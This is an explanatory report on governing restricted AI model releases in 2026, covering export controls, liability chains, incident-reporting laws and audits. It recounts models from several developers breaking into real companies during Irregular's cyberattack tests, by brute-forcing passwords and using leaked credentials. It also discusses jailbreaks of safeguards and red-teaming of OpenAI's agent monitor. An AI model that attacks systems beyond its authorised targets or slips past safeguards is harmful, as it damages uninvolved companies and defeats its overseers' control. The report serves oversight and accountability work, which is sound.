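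If a developer can identify an organisation but not its individual users, it has to cut off the whole organisation to block any of them. Suppose one in ten users is a foreign national, spread at random across teams. A team of ten then has a 35% chance of including none (0.9^10), and a team of 50 has about a 0.5% chance (0.9^50). To be sure of blocking every foreign national, the developer would have to cut off nearly every team of 50. Each cutoff would also block about 45 people the developer was allowed to serve.

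The mark in the table would be fairly private, because the bank would send only a yes or a no and keep the passports. But everyone later in the chain would have to trust the bank's answer, and somebody would have to build the system in advance, because an order that takes effect within hours leaves no time to build it.

Lutnick's letter of 26 June solved the problem by also exempting the listed organisations' foreign employees, so Anthropic needed to know only which organisation an account belonged to. The exemption, as Axios quotes it, mentions employees but not contractors. A listed company might therefore still have needed a licence for a foreign contractor.

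### Can using a model count as an export?

Governments wrote export controls mostly for goods and technical information that move from one country or person to another. The Biden administration extended them to AI models in January 2025 with the AI Diffusion Rule, which required licences for exporting the weights of certain advanced models. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it wouldn't enforce the rule, but the rule remained in the regulations for another year and a half.

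Lutnick didn't rely on it in June 2026. He sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a particular company needs a licence for particular exports. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two grounds for the letter:

- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department impose interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security.
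- Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets it require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

The law firm Mayer Brown considers several parts of Lutnick's letter new. The letter covered the model itself, while the 2025 rule covered weights. The law defines controlled technology as information needed to develop, produce or use some other item, but Lutnick didn't name an item for which Fable 5 was needed. The department had also never used the risk of diversion to a few countries' intelligence services to require a licence for every foreign person.

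The biggest step was treating API access as an export. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took the view that using cloud software remotely isn't an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Those opinions were still on its website. Congress was also considering a Remote Access Security Act to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests BIS didn't already have it.

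The department might answer that a model's output can itself be dangerous technical information, such as a working exploit. Mayer Brown mentions a narrower reading, that the government was targeting the models' offensive output rather than claiming authority over AI models in general. That reading would be easier to defend, but it fits badly with a letter that restricted all use of Fable 5, including help with an essay.

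A customer with employees in Canada, Legion LegalTech, sued to overturn the directive, arguing in part that it exceeded the government's legal authority. The government lifted the controls soon afterwards, so a court may have little reason to decide the question.

BIS has since extended its reach over remote access through a public rule, though this rule applies to chips. Since 19 November 2026, a supplier of advanced chips or servers has needed a licence if it knows they are going to a data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing power to certain companies. These are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, another country under a US arms embargo, or Macau. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had previously advised that providing computing capacity as a service fell outside its regulations.

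The new rule is easier to apply than the June directive because a data centre can look up who owns a corporate customer without knowing the nationality of anyone who works there. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule also covers computing power that reaches a restricted company through an intermediary, and that BIS expects suppliers to keep records of the data centre's checks on its customers. If the data centre refuses to provide the information, the law presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). This gives each company a reason to ask the next one for records, which nobody had before 12 June. A restricted company can still hide behind a front company, and the rule doesn't restrict a Chinese citizen who works for a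 French firm.

Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that BIS used the same rule to formally rescind the AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on weights. This removed the general US export rule for weights, which nobody can recall once they are shared. The government had already claimed power over hosted access, which a developer can cut off at any time. To restrict a particular model, the government's fastest option is probably still to send its developer another letter.

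### The security case and the objections

Lutnick acted because officials feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The fear was reasonable in principle, because Fable 5 is the same model as Mythos 5 with stricter safeguards. A broad enough jailbreak would have given every user the abilities that Anthropic reserved for vetted partners. If a government waits for complete evidence, it may act too late. If it suspends a hosted model over a false alarm, it can reverse the suspension.

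Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, defended the decision at a House hearing in July. S&P Global (2026) quotes him as saying that it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks. He added that is-informed letters, unlike licences, didn't need other agencies' approval. The government hasn't made that evaluation public.

Anthropic has published more, and its findings weaken the case for this order. In its tests, less capable models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, found the same vulnerabilities that Fable 5 had found in Amazon's report. Every model tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the exploit demonstration. If that is right, blocking Fable 5 denied Chinese intelligence little that it couldn't get from Chinese models. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an interest in the result, but the government lifted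 the controls after Anthropic fixed this one technique.

Nationality was also a poor way to identify dangerous users. A jailbreak works as well for an American criminal as for a foreign one, and a foreign intelligence service can use a false identity or somebody else's account. Anthropic had already found thousands of fraudulent accounts used to get around its ban on users in China. The government probably chose nationality because export law gave it power over foreign persons, and it had no comparable law for unsafe models.

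Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases. It wants a law to set out a transparent, fair and clear process "grounded in technical facts". It objected that if withdrawing models over narrow jailbreaks became the general standard, nearly all new releases would stop, because every developer's safeguards have such weaknesses.

OpenAI objects to government approval itself and doesn't want this kind of process to become "the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from users, including security teams and partners abroad. GPT-5.6 was delayed by only 13 days, a modest wait in exchange for extra testing. The delay would be more serious if officials had to review a list of customers before each release, with no deadline.

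OpenAI described its preview as voluntary, but the law firm Spencer Fane (2026) argues that directives backed by criminal penalties make the voluntary scheme coercive in practice. Kessler's testimony supports this. When a congressman asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward, Kessler replied that BIS has "tools at our disposal" to restrict a model if its developer ignores the route in the June order, and that the industry now knows this. OpenAI could have refused the White House's request, but it would have been refusing two weeks after Anthropic had to shut down its newest models.

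Written rules would let a developer prepare. If it knew an order would name organisations, it could keep an accurate list of accounts. If it knew an order would restrict access by citizenship, it could start collecting citizenship records or argue publicly against the requirement. In August, an official said the administration had finalised the voluntary framework from the June order, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, and *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) listed which models it covers and who may read it among the unanswered questions.

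Six technology companies have also signed a voluntary accord with the White House on their internal controls. On 3 December they agreed on dates for hiring auditors and convening board committees, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The dates cover the companies' supervision of their own models, not how much notice or evidence the government must give a developer before ordering a model withdrawn.

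## Who is answerable when an intermediary fails?

When a partner or contractor fails, its contracts mostly determine which company pays, and statutes determine who must notify the authorities. An outsider harmed by the failure may have no contract with any of the companies involved. Several businesses were in that position in 2026, when AI models from four developers broke into their systems during tests run with the evaluation firm Irregular.

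### How duties pass down the chain

A contract normally binds only the companies that sign it. In the earlier bank example, the developer has a contract with the cloud host, the host has one with the software vendor, and the vendor has one with the bank. If a contractor who maintains the vendor's servers misuses the model, the developer has no agreement with that contractor to enforce. The developer therefore requires the host to put certain terms, called flow-down clauses, into its own contracts, and the host requires the vendor to do the same. Some developers also make the vendor accept their terms directly, but that agreement still doesn't bind the vendor's contractors.

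The table lists the main terms, with invented details.

| Term | What it might require | How it weakens further down |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted uses | The vendor may scan code that its customers own and may not resell access. | The developer can't see who the customers are. |
| Security | Every company protects logins and weights as well as the developer does. | Small firms may promise more than they can deliver. |
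| Subcontractor approval | The vendor names each subcontractor and waits for consent. | The developer approves a firm, whose staff then change. |
| Incident notice | Each company reports suspected misuse or theft within 72 hours. | Every link in the chain adds its own 72 hours. |
| Audit rights | The developer may inspect the host's records. | The right often ends with the host's own records. |
| Indemnity | A company that breaks the terms covers the losses this causes others. | Each contract caps the amount. |

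Notice periods add up. After a model is stolen, a contractor may tell the vendor on the third day, the vendor may tell the host on the sixth, and the host may tell the developer on the ninth. By then the thief has had the model for nine days, even though all three companies met their notice deadlines.

Caps work similarly. Suppose a subcontractor's mistake causes $10 million of damage, which the developer pays. The developer claims on the vendor's indemnity, which is capped at $2 million, and the vendor claims on the subcontractor's, which is capped at $200,000. The developer ends up paying $8 million, the vendor $1.8 million, and the subcontractor $200,000, or 2% of the damage.

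*AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, a column in SC Media, argues that contracts for testing AI models set out the targets, the systems that are off limits and the conditions for stopping, but assume that the test environment works as both sides believe. The column suggests that a customer should be able to find out months later whether a faulty set-up affected its tests. To make this possible, the evaluator has to record the version and configuration used for each run and who approved them. Cloud hosts could keep similar records for restricted models.

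### Where the chain breaks

The first sign of harm often appears outside the chain. A company that finds an intruder in its database probably can't tell that the intruder was an AI model, let alone whose. Even if it can, no contract entitles it to an explanation. It may also miss the intrusion. SC Media reports that two of the organisations Anthropic managed to reach after the Irregular tests hadn't detected the break-in.

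The company with a duty to act on misuse may have no records of how the model was used. When a model runs on Bedrock or in a customer's own data centre, the developer normally can't see the requests, so it depends on someone else to notice misuse and report it. A contract clause requiring the host to report misuse is of little use if the host never searches its logs.

### Four developers and one evaluation firm

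Irregular builds simulated computer networks where developers test how well their models can carry out cyberattacks. According to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, one test measured whether a model could help a malicious employee steal data from a company's production database. Irregular made up the company's name without realising that it matched a real internet domain. The test environment was also mistakenly connected to the internet. Most runs stayed inside the simulation, but in a handful the models attacked the real site.

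The developers disclosed their cases over seven weeks:

| Developer | Date in 2026 | Its explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 30 July | A "misunderstanding" between Anthropic and its evaluation partner |
| OpenAI | 4 August | A misconfigured test environment |
| Meta | 5 August | "A misconfiguration by Irregular" |
| Google | 18 September | Gemini mistook the sites for authorised targets |

Meta blamed Irregular most directly. *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing* (Griffin and Metz) identifies the model as Muse Spark 1.1, which exploited a vulnerability in an outside service. Meta said it learned of the break-in from Irregular and promised a full retrospective. *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test* (Hamit, 2026) reports Irregular's reply that the model had not escaped from a secure environment or done anything sophisticated.

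Google's case dates from May. Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026) reports that Gemini got into one company's system by repeatedly trying passwords and into two others with login details it found in public repositories. Google said that Gemini stopped once it determined that the systems belonged to real companies, and that it caused no damage. Google also said the behaviour wasn't misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developer didn't intend). The company made sure the three companies knew about the incidents, and it worked with Irregular to change the testing procedures.

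Irregular told the affected developers about the problem in late July, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). The Russian outlet The Insider reports in *Gemini во время тестов взломал три компании* that Google confirmed its case publicly only after the Wall Street Journal asked about it. Google said it hadn't needed to announce the matter because its safety checks had worked as intended. That is a weak reason, because Gemini had already broken into three companies before it stopped, though stopping probably limited the harm.

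Irregular accepted that the choice of name was a "human oversight". It added that the real site lacked several common security measures, which made it easy for most leading models to exploit. EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026) reports that in November Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, said the isolation controls hadn't been configured for the tests and that the company corrected this the same day.

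Irregular was probably most at fault, since it built the environment and chose the name. But the developers had some influence too. Anthropic explained that its prompt told Claude it had no internet access but didn't limit where it could look for its target. Irregular now plans to document each test's set-up and assumptions more clearly with its customers, which suggests the two sides hadn't properly agreed on them beforehand.

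The number of failures is also in dispute. Irregular traced its customers' disclosures to a single test scenario and said they were "not materially separate incidents", but Anthropic found three incidents, each in a different scenario. In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, the computer scientist Alan Woodward objects that incidents can share a cause and still be separate. The number affects how much blame Irregular deserves, because one unlucky name is a slip, while open internet access in several scenarios suggests that a basic control was missing.

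Irregular said it had waited to publish its account until all the relevant customers had commented, though Google apparently had not yet commented. An intermediary has reason to let its customers speak first, but the public then has to wait until the last customer has spoken.

The break-ins were hard to find in the logs. Irregular says they happened in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps and in tests where the model was supposed to be attacking something. Anthropic found six affected runs among 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500. But in an environment with no intended internet access, an alert for any outside connection would have caught them without anyone judging what the model was doing.

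The Record reports that neither Irregular nor its customers have said publicly whether they told regulators. It also criticizes Irregular for not saying whether the affected companies had been told. Irregular does say in its account that they were told, but not who told them or when.

### What the law requires in December 2026

#### European Union

The EU's AI Act assigns duties by role. It presumes that a general-purpose model, one that can do many different tasks, poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. The restricted models discussed so far are very likely above that threshold.

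| Role | Duties |
|---|---|
| Provider of a general-purpose model | Keep technical documentation, tell companies that build on the model what it can and can't do, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data |
| Provider of a model with systemic risk | All of these, and also test the model, reduce its risks, protect the model and its physical infrastructure, and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay |
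| Company that modifies the model | The provider's duties for its own modification, if the change is large enough |
| Company that builds a product on it | A provider's duties for the product, if the Act classes the product as high-risk |
| Deployer of a high-risk product | Follow the instructions, have people supervise it, keep its logs for at least six months, and report serious incidents to the provider and the authorities |

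The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk products until December 2027 at the earliest. For now, a bank that uses a code-checking tool has no duty under the Act to report an incident. Even once the duties apply, such a tool might not count as high-risk.

The Act requires a model's provider to protect it and makes no exception for weights stored on a cloud partner's machines. The provider can contract this work out to the partner but remains answerable to the regulator.

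The Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as death, serious damage to health or property, or lasting disruption of critical infrastructure. Stealing a model's weights doesn't meet that definition unless someone uses them to cause such harm. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models partly closes this gap. Developers who sign its safety chapter commit to reporting a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights, within five days. But the code is voluntary, as Özcan and colleagues note.

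Under European Commission guidelines, a company that modifies a model generally becomes the provider of the modified version if its changes took more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the original training took 3 × 10^26 calculations, the threshold is 10^26, which few licensees could afford. Training away a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that. A licensee who does so makes the model considerably more dangerous, usually without taking on a provider's duties.

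#### California

California's SB 53 applies to frontier developers, companies that train a model with more than 10^26 calculations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive of AI laws, lists four kinds:

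- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or changing or stealing them, if this results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion of damage in a single incident;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

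If someone stole a model's weights, the developer would therefore have nothing to report under the first item until somebody was hurt, however capable the model. Unauthorised use of a hosted model, as with Mythos Preview, doesn't involve access to the weights. The break-ins during Irregular's tests don't seem to fit any of the four items either.

Only the developer has to report, though a host, evaluator or deployer may use the channel that the state provides for the public. Giving a model to an outside firm mainly for evaluation doesn't count as deploying it, so a developer can run tests like Irregular's before it publishes the transparency report that the law requires at release.

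Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish how they secure "unreleased model weights". It is unclear whether that covers copies at a cloud host once the model is on sale. The state keeps incident reports out of public records and will publish anonymised annual summaries from 2027, so a company would probably not learn from either that a model had entered its systems.

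#### New York

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The act requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Department of Financial Services within 72 hours. According to Hochul's memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), the 72 hours begin when the developer determines that an incident has occurred. If a developer takes a month to decide, its report may not arrive much sooner than it would under California's 15-day deadline.

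The Wikipedia article *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* gives a definition close to California's, in which access to the weights counts only if it results in death or injury. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* describes an earlier, broader version, under which unauthorised access to the weights could be reportable because it suggested the model could cause critical harm, even if it hadn't yet. The amendments brought New York's law closer to California's and made it less useful for detecting theft early.

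The next table applies these definitions to four incidents. In every case, the duty falls on the developer.

| Incident | California | New York, from 2027 | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone steals weights, with no known injury | No report | No report | Within five days, if the developer signed the code's safety chapter |
| Someone steals weights and people die as a result | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Without undue delay |
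| An outsider uses a hosted model but does no harm | No report | No report | No report |
| A model under test breaks into a company but does little damage | No report | No report | Probably no report |

These laws also don't compensate victims. New York's RAISE Act gives private parties no right to sue, according to IRMI, a publisher on risk and insurance. A company that Gemini or Muse Spark broke into would have to rely on older law, such as negligence. The Record also raises possible questions under computer misuse and data protection laws.

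US agencies have since asked for more than the state laws require. On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA published ten voluntary practices for incidents in training and testing highly capable AI agents. Their definition of an incident, quoted in National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, covers significant "uninstructed" actions that compromise the operator's controls, including implicit limits on the task. The Irregular cases would probably count, since the models had instructions to attack a simulated company but not a real one.

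The agencies recommend a strict list of permitted network connections, which would probably have stopped the models from reaching the real sites. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, they also ask organisations to report near-misses to the government and, where appropriate, to share details of incidents with the public as early as feasible. Google's decision to say nothing until a newspaper asked would be hard to reconcile with these requests, though Google made it before the agencies issued the practices.

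### Three rules for dividing responsibility

Legislators or courts could make the developer pay for all harm, make whoever had control pay, or leave the companies to divide responsibility by contract. The table applies each rule to the Irregular tests and to a hypothetical leak, in which a vendor's subcontractor shares its login and outsiders use the model to attack a hospital.

| Rule | Irregular tests | Subcontractor's leak | Strongest objection |
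|---|---|---|---|
| Developer pays for everything | Google and Meta compensate the companies their models entered | The developer compensates the hospital | Developers will share models only with partners large enough to reimburse them |
| Whoever had control pays | Mostly Irregular, with some dispute over the developers' instructions | The subcontractor, and perhaps the vendor that should have supervised it | The victim has to prove who had control, using records it can't see |
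| Companies divide it by contract | Depends on contracts that the victims haven't seen | Depends on several contracts and their caps | The victim never agreed to any of it |

Making the developer pay is easiest for the victim, who needs to know only whose model it was. It also gives the developer a reason to check its partners. A serious objection is that developers might use fewer outside testers, since the best one available may be a small evaluation firm that can't cover a large loss. They might then find fewer dangers before release.

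Making the company in control pay puts the cost on a party that could have prevented the harm. Irregular could have cut off the internet connection far more easily than any of the companies the models broke into could have defended itself. But control is often divided. In the invented leak, the subcontractor had the login, the vendor chose the subcontractor, the host ran the model, and the developer decided which alerts to require. Each would have a reason to blame the others, and the hospital would have to work out who was at fault without their logs. The subcontractor might also go bankrupt long before it had paid for the damage.

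Contracts can fit a particular arrangement better than a general rule can, and the companies know more about their systems than a legislator does. But contracts can also leave the party in control with too little at stake. Suppose a network check costs an evaluator $50,000 and cuts the chance of a $10 million accident from 2% to 0.2%. The check prevents $180,000 of expected damage, far more than it costs. But if the contract makes the evaluator pay only 20% of any damage, the check saves the evaluator just $36,000, which is less than it costs. The evaluator's share would have to be at least 28% for the check to pay for itself.

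Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include AI companies and civil society groups, divides the work rather than the cost. Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2023) names a main actor for each precaution, and often a secondary one that should support or adapt it. The version for openly available models includes these:

| Precaution | Main actor | Secondary actor |
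|---|---|---|
| Safety and misuse evaluations, including external ones | Model provider | Companies that adapt the model or build applications |
| Guidance and safety tools for those downstream | Model provider | Companies that adapt the model |
| A licence that prohibits harmful uses | Model provider | None |
| Rules for models on a hosting service | Hosting service | None |
| Safeguards for a particular use | Companies that adapt the model or build applications | None |

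This is closest to the rule based on control, because each precaution goes to a company that can carry it out. It would have helped less with Irregular. The guidance makes the provider mainly responsible for external evaluations and mentions that these evaluations can create new risks, but it doesn't list the evaluator as an actor for that precaution. It is also voluntary and doesn't settle who pays when two companies each thought the other had handled something. Partnership on AI has a separate checklist for restricted releases of frontier models.

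Combining the three rules seems better than using any one alone. An injured outsider could claim from the developer, which could then recover the money from whichever company had control. The companies could still divide the loss among themselves by contract, but they couldn't reduce what the outsider receives. Under this approach, Google would have paid any losses the three companies suffered from the Irregular tests, then argued with Irregular about the network settings. The developer would still lose money if a small contractor couldn't pay its share. Requiring contractors to carry insurance would reduce that risk, though the premiums could drive some small evaluation firms out of the market.

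## How can an outsider check that a staged release was run as promised?

An outsider can check much of a staged release, but only if the partners and hosts open their records as well as the developer. In late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Those evaluators mostly study the models and the developers' safeguards, so they are unlikely to learn who used a restricted model at a partner or whether a host copied the weights.

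### Five claims to test

The promise that only trusted partners have the model is too vague to check. The table breaks it into claims that a record or an experiment could contradict.

| Claim | Evidence | Who holds it | How it could be faked or missing | Test that doesn't rely on the developer's word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only approved parties had access | Lists of approved users, logs of logins and requests | Developer, partner, and host if there is one | A user lends a login, or somebody deletes part of a log | Match the partner's log against the developer's or host's |
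| The weights stayed where the developer said | Records of copies, key releases and outgoing data | Host, or whoever runs the key server | A technician who copies a drive may leave no record | Count key releases against approved machines; try to steal a dummy file |
| Safeguards were on for each group | Classifier settings, logs of blocked requests | Developer, or the partner if it runs the model | The developer recognises the tester's account and treats it more strictly | Send requests that should be blocked from ordinary-looking accounts |
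| Each widening met its gate | The gate as first written, test results | Developer; outside testers have their own results | The developer lowers the bar afterwards or leaves out a bad test | Get the results from the testers and compare them with a dated copy of the gate |
| Companies reported incidents in time | Alerts, emails, notices to authorities | Every company in the chain | A company claims to have discovered the incident later than it did | Stage a harmless leak and time the reports |

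Developers can sign their records cryptographically, which lets an outsider check who made a claim and whether it was changed later, but not whether it is true. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the AI security industry coalition CoSAI, proposes signed claims about a model, such as how its developer made it or how it scored on a test. If a claim turns out to be false, the coalition's remedy is to trust the signer less in future.

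A developer could sign a list of hashes, one for each file in the model, so that an auditor can confirm that a host is running the version that passed the tests. The auditor would have the host recalculate the hashes, ideally just before it loads the files, and compare them with the signed list.

### Matching two logs

Suppose a developer hosts a model for a partner whose 40 approved users reach it through a gateway, a program that records each request. In one month the gateway records 41,200 requests, but the developer records 43,900. An auditor matches the entries by time and request number and finds 2,700 that appear only in the developer's log. Of these, 2,300 are automatic retries after network errors. The other 400 came at night from an address outside the partner's network, which suggests that someone stole an API key. The partner had no record of those 400 requests, and the developer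 accepted them because the key was valid.

This test finds people who bypass the partner's systems, but it misses an employee who lends a colleague a login, because both logs then contain the same entries. The Mythos Preview group reportedly used a contractor's legitimate access, so the two logs might have matched. To catch such cases, an auditor also needs a list of the people assigned to the model and has to ask some of them whether they sent the requests recorded under their names.

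The developer or the partner could edit its log of requests before the auditor arrives. If each sends the auditor a hash of its log every day, neither can later change an entry without the auditor noticing. They could still agree to leave the same requests out from the start, though a partner has little reason to help a developer hide a theft of the partner's own credentials.

For a model on Amazon Bedrock, the developer has no logs to hand over, so an auditor with only the developer's permission can't do this test.

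### Counting keys and looking for copies

Encrypting the weights creates a better record, because the key must be released again each time the machine starts the model. NVIDIA's *Required Capabilities* calls for a log of attestations and key releases that leaves out prompts, answers, weights, keys and customer data, so an auditor can read it without seeing anything the customer wants to keep private.

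Suppose a partner has eight approved servers, and its maintenance records list 14 restarts during a stage. The auditor expects 22 key releases, eight for the first starts and 14 for the restarts. If the log contains 25, the partner has to explain the other three. They may be unrecorded failed starts, or there may be a ninth server. The auditor should get the log from a key server that the partner doesn't control, because the partner could otherwise delete the extra entries. If a thief has extracted an approved chip's signing key, the thief's machine would look like an approved one in the log, so the unexpected total might be the only evidence of it.

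No such count exists for readable weights on a host's servers. The auditor can examine access approvals and outgoing traffic, but no record can prove that nobody made a copy. A more informative test is to place a dummy file the size of the weights behind the same protections and pay a security team to steal it. If the team succeeds, the protections are inadequate. If it fails, the auditor knows that one capable team failed within the time and rules it had, which is weak evidence that the protections would stop executives who can change the rules.

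### Test accounts and staged leaks

To test the safeguards, an auditor can open accounts under different names and borrow seats from partners, so that it has access in every group. Every day, a program should send requests from each group that the classifiers ought to block for that group. If a classifier was off for one day of a 90-day stage, an auditor who tested on three random days would have only a 3.3% chance of picking that day. The auditor also has to keep changing the requests, or the developer could train the classifier to recognise them.

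The developer has to agree to the auditor's test beforehand, since it would otherwise ban the accounts. The developer would then know that a test was under way, but not which accounts were part of it. The auditor can test vetting in the same way by submitting applications that ought to fail.

Tests like these can find faults that a company doesn't know about. An employee of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, and one from the research group Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents. METR says they found new vulnerabilities. That system monitors agents inside OpenAI, but an auditor could attack the monitoring of partners in the same way.

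An outsider can check a stage gate only if the developer wrote it down before seeing the results. The developer can publish the gate or deposit a dated copy with the auditor. The auditor should then get every result directly from the outside testers, including any the developer would prefer not to disclose. Anthropic announced no pass mark for the release of Fable 5, so even an outsider with full access to the results couldn't determine whether the safeguards passed.

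To test incident reporting, the auditor can arrange for one partner to "leak" a key that opens only a dummy model, then time how long the news takes to reach the developer. The drill would reveal a delay, like the nine days in the earlier example of notice periods, before a real thief could exploit it.

### How many partners or users to inspect

Even an auditor with a limited budget might as well inspect every partner if the goal is a 95% chance of catching a single violator. Suppose one of 100 partners breaks the rules, and an inspection always detects it. If the auditor picks partners at random, the chance of including the violator equals the share inspected, so a 95% chance requires 95 inspections. Inspecting the other five would remove the remaining 5% chance of missing the violator.

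Sampling works better when there are more violators to find:

| Violators among 100 partners | Inspections needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95 |
| 2 | 78 |
| 5 | 45 |

With five violators, 45 inspections would probably find at least one but miss others. That isn't good enough for a restricted model, because a single partner can leak access or a copy.

Inspections can also miss violations. If each visit has an 80% chance of detecting a violation, visiting every partner gives only an 80% chance of catching a lone violator. A second, independent round raises that to 96%. But if two people need a week for each visit, one round of 200 partners takes 400 person-weeks, or eight to nine people working for a year. It takes less work to match everyone's logs automatically, visit the partners whose logs don't agree, and add a few random visits so that no partner can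 count on avoiding one.

If 1% of a large population of users break the rules, the chance that n randomly chosen users all comply is 0.99^n, which first falls below 5% at n = 299. An auditor who inspects 299 random users therefore has a 95% chance of finding at least one violator, again assuming that an inspection always detects a breach. The required sample size is about the same for 100,000 users as for 10 million.

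If an inspection detects only half of all breaches, the auditor needs to inspect 598 users. If only 0.1% of users break the rules, it needs to inspect 2,995, even with perfect inspections.

Finding no violations in a random sample of 299 users doesn't show that everyone followed the rules. If 500 of 100,000 users broke them, the auditor would still have a 22% chance of finding none of the violators. Random sampling is also a poor way to find one particular thief, and alerts on unusual use work better for that. The auditor has to draw the sample from the accounts in the request log, because the list of approved users would leave out everyone who got in without approval.

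### What Anthropic's policy requires

Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard of 2025 required plans for audits. Anthropic expected the audits to include an independent check of its risk assessment, a test of whether a sample of its controls worked in practice, and regular simulated attacks by well-known experts. The findings had to go to management, but Anthropic didn't have to publish them. Anthropic reported that outside audits of its first design had led to important suggestions, but the public learned little from those audits.

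The standard covered partners, at least on paper, because the criteria Anthropic had to meet on partners' machines included the one on audits. But it didn't give auditors the right to enter a host's data centre or read the host's logs.

The July 2026 version of the policy relies on outside review of Anthropic's Risk Reports. Anthropic has to commission a full review only if a report covers a model that could automate or dramatically speed up AI research and is so heavily redacted that a reader couldn't judge its conclusions. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, calls the first condition a very high bar. A restricted cyber model could easily fail to meet that condition.

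Anthropic says that since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps govern the company, has also been able to request a review, and that the Trust must approve the reviewers. About once a year, a third party must check whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures. That review doesn't cover whether the results were adequate. Under the policy, none of these reviewers is sent to a partner or host, so they would mostly depend on what Anthropic tells them about partners and hosts.

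Anthropic has asked for more outside review than this minimum. METR reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August Risk Report, on automated research and on misaligned models. An earlier review, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, noted that Anthropic's February report relied substantially on evidence that isn't public, and METR didn't assess whether Anthropic was right to leave it out. These reviews cover the risks from models, and none of them is an audit of a partner programme such as Glasswing or Daybreak.

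### Evaluators inside the developer

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in the company. Sam Altman then promised evaluators "employee-like access" at OpenAI.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, so it gives evaluators, starting with METR, deep access and has them publish reasoned conclusions. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees got office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can demand narrowly defined redactions. METR may criticise those redactions in public as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material.

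Other evaluators get less. Anthropic has three tiers, and those in the lowest, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, need its approval to publish.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with four organisations, which it named in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table draws partly on Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and the terms the blogger thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

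| Evaluator at OpenAI | What it examines | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research (six people, four months) | Whether models work against their developer's intentions, and whether safeguards would detect it | OpenAI chooses which staff it may freely talk to |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than the assessment METR had proposed |
| Transluce (six weeks) | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Can't publish results about models used only internally |
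| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Several researchers consider this far less than Altman promised, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, complained to NPR that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for this work, that it expects to deepen the arrangements, and that evaluators may ask to speak to more staff.

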